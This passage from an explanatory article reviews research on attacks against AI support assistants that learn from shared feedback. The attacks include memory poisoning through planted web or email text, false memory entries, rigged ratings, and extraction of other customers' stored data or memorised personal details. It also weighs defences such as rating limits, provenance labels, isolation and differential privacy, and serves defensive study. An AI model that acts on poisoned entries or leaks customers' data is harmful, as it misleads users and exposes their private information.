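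*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises attacks of this kind as impractical because the attacker needs access to the memory or to the victim's assistant. That objection is fair for a personal assistant with a private memory, but it doesn't apply to a feedback store that serves a whole product, since any customer can contribute to it.

People without an account can also plant text in web pages, emails or documents that an assistant reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% for such attacks on two assistants. The paper excludes memories shared between users, so the figure doesn't measure the risk from hostile customers.

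Planted text can do harm without containing instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false statements to an assistant's memory, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These statements made up only 1.2% of the memory but reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. The attack was more targeted than that share suggests, because the attacker knew the test questions and planted three false entries for each one.

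### Which attack is easier to undo

A poisoned label affects the model only after the next training run, but it is then hard to trace, because the developer can't tell from a wrong answer which ratings caused it. The developer has to search the rating log for suspicious accounts and then retrain the model without their ratings.

A poisoned store entry takes effect immediately, but if the application logs which entries it placed in each prompt, an employee investigating a bad answer can find the entry and delete it the same day.

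### One customer's details in another's prompt

Suppose the assistant tells the headphone buyer, "We'll collect the parcel from 12 Elm Road and refund the card ending 4417." The buyer clicks thumbs-up, and the system stores the answer as a good example. When another customer asks about a collection, the system puts that answer in the prompt, including the address and card digits. The model may copy them into its answer or reveal them to someone who asks to see its examples.

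*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how many stored requests an ordinary user could deliberately extract. With 30 prompts, the researchers recovered 50 of the 200 requests stored by a health-records assistant and 26 of the 200 stored by a shopping assistant. Each prompt could reveal at most four requests from the first assistant and three from the second, because they retrieved no more than that at a time. When each assistant stored 500 requests, 30 prompts recovered 59 and 34, which was more requests but a smaller share of the store.

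Ordinary searches can also return entries that the searcher has no right to see. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a shared-memory service returned such entries in 43.9% of 164 tests.

A stored answer that is right for one user can be wrong for another, even when nothing private leaks. In *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), honest users gave an assistant reasonable instructions, such as treating "last year" as the past 12 months. When other users then asked related questions, the stored instruction changed the result in 57–71% of runs. The rate would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs of users whose needs conflicted. Many of the failures were confident wrong answers that a user would have no reason to question.

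### Personal details memorised in training

Fine-tuning on customers' conversations can also put their personal details into the model's weights. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added email addresses and phone numbers to the training data between 1 and 50 times each. They then gave the model the text that preceded each detail and checked whether the detail appeared in its reply.

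Two of the four models, with one and two billion parameters, revealed at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. A third model did so at 50 repetitions. The fourth, VaultGemma, never did. Google had originally trained it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the weights. Part of the fine-tuning trained all four models to identify and repeat personal details, which may have made extraction easier than it would be from a support assistant. Still, a customer who signs every message with a phone number could easily repeat it ten times.

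*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that frequency was a poor predictor of memorisation. That result covers details that appeared only in the model's input, whereas Noor and colleagues trained the models to write the details. Fine-tuning on liked answers is closer to Noor and colleagues' case, because the model learns to write the details in those answers.

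The training method also affects how much private text a model repeats. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports almost no copying of training text when developers train only a small adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. But Noor and colleagues also used adapters, so adapters alone don't sufficiently protect details that occur many times. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that a model was less likely to repeat private data used only to train its reward model than data used to train the model itself directly on preferences.

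### Limiting accounts and requiring agreement

If each account can give at most $m$ ratings, an attacker who needs $N$ ratings needs about $N/m$ accounts. Hillel and colleagues didn't test a limit, but with a limit of five, the 100 hostile ratings in their experiment would have taken 20 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) uses this reasoning to estimate the cost of an attack on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes. Without any defence, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for software to recognise the target model's answers. An attacker rating answers in a product with one model wouldn't need that software, so the protection from a limit depends on how hard it is to open accounts. A limit also discards ratings from the most active honest users.

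A developer can also wait until several users agree before using an answer, but this is slow for uncommon questions. If 1% of customers leave a rating and the developer requires three ratings, about 300 customers have to see an answer before it qualifies, even if all the raters agree. Excluding people who disagree with the majority, as BlenderBot 3's developers did, also excludes honest users with unusual needs.

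Using agreement between users to filter out bad feedback works only if the users are independent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that a defence based on agreement between memory entries fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent false ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that filtering out votes that contradicted past results reduced manipulation, but attackers could still move a model up more than six places.

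*SMSR* (2026) has the model answer each question several times, with different random parts of the memory removed, and takes the majority verdict. Combined with signatures on authorised entries, this cut the success rate of attacks by an ordinary user from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials. The method keeps all the feedback but requires several model runs per question.

### Separating customers and checking entries

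Giving each customer a separate store prevents the search from returning another customer's entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with invented users in which separate stores worked, and so did filtering a shared store by owner or checking who owned the results before the model read them. Separate stores can still leak through outside tools that the assistant uses. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), attackers extracted up to 80% of stored records this way.

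Occasional customers lose the most when corrections aren't shared, because someone who contacts a shop once a year would have an almost empty feedback store. Dosu's compromise of sharing corrections within one organisation suits business software better than a shop.

The alternative is to check or clean each entry before sharing it. Yang and colleagues had a language model remove instructions that applied only to one user. This cut harmful carry-over from 57% to 6% for workplace chat, but only from 60% to 41% on one health-records database, because the instructions survived in the stored code. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a study of private data passing between cooperating agents, cleaning reduced leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% but also lowered task success by 4.7 points.

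Checking for malicious content is less reliable. The system Karunanidhi tested had four stages of screening and rejected none of the 360 false statements. A reviewer can't identify a false refund period from its wording and has to compare it with the returns policy. When Dong, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag risky requests, it caught 123 of 135 attacks on one health database but also flagged 34 of 50 honest requests. On the shopping assistant, it flagged no honest requests but missed most of the attacks.

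*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how such checks affect an assistant when nobody is attacking it. A check before writing to memory blocked only 0.4% of messages. Another check, applied when the assistant retrieved memories, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer found no justification for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Neither check measurably reduced accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

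### Recording where entries came from

A provenance record identifies who or what supplied an entry. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested such records with six current models in a simulated office assistant. Outside documents contained false payment details and similar traps. In one version, the model received a label marking each memory as trusted or untrusted. In another, the software also blocked payments and data transfers triggered by untrusted memories unless the user confirmed them.

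Each cell gives the results for no defence, labels alone and enforced rules, in that order. The last column comes from runs without an attacker.

| Model | Planted entries that caused a wrong action | Requests completed correctly without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
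| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Labels alone protected some models well but made most of them ask more questions than the enforced rules did. The extra questions arose because the system merged trusted and untrusted notes on the same subject and marked the result as untrusted, so the model asked users to repeat things they had already said. The enforced rules kept trusted and untrusted notes separate. Their remaining failures, all with Llama, came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of the bad requests, 15% of the planted entries succeeded.

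Motwani's attacks were simple and didn't adapt to the defence. The design also relies on a user who knows the right payment details. A customer asking about refunds can't confirm what another customer said about the policy, so the shop's staff would have to check it.

Ranking entries by source avoids these interruptions but can discard the feedback the store exists to collect. The ranking in Karunanidhi's system originally gave trusted sources too small an advantage to make a difference. A larger advantage raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when the untrusted entries were mostly harmless. But when the correct information also came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of it and accuracy fell to 4%. A shop that treats every customer as untrusted would have the same problem with their corrections.

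### Removing what an attacker added

Provenance records also let the developer roll back an attack by deleting everything from a hostile account. Motwani found that this works only if the record survives when the assistant rewrites its notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how a summary can make text from a web page look like the assistant's own note. Rollback can also remove harmless entries. *MemSecBench* (2026) checks for this after a repair, and Motwani reports that in its tests harmless entries were often missing along with the malicious one.

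A developer can't delete a rating from a model's weights in this way, so protection during training matters more. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with differential privacy, they recovered none of the planted details from any of them, even after 50 repetitions, though the models lost some accuracy on their tasks. Differential privacy limits each example's influence, which might also weaken hostile ratings, but 100 ratings pushing the same way could still add up, and the experiment didn't test this. If an attack succeeds, the developer can restore the previous model, but loses what the new one learned from honest users until they can train again without the hostile ratings.
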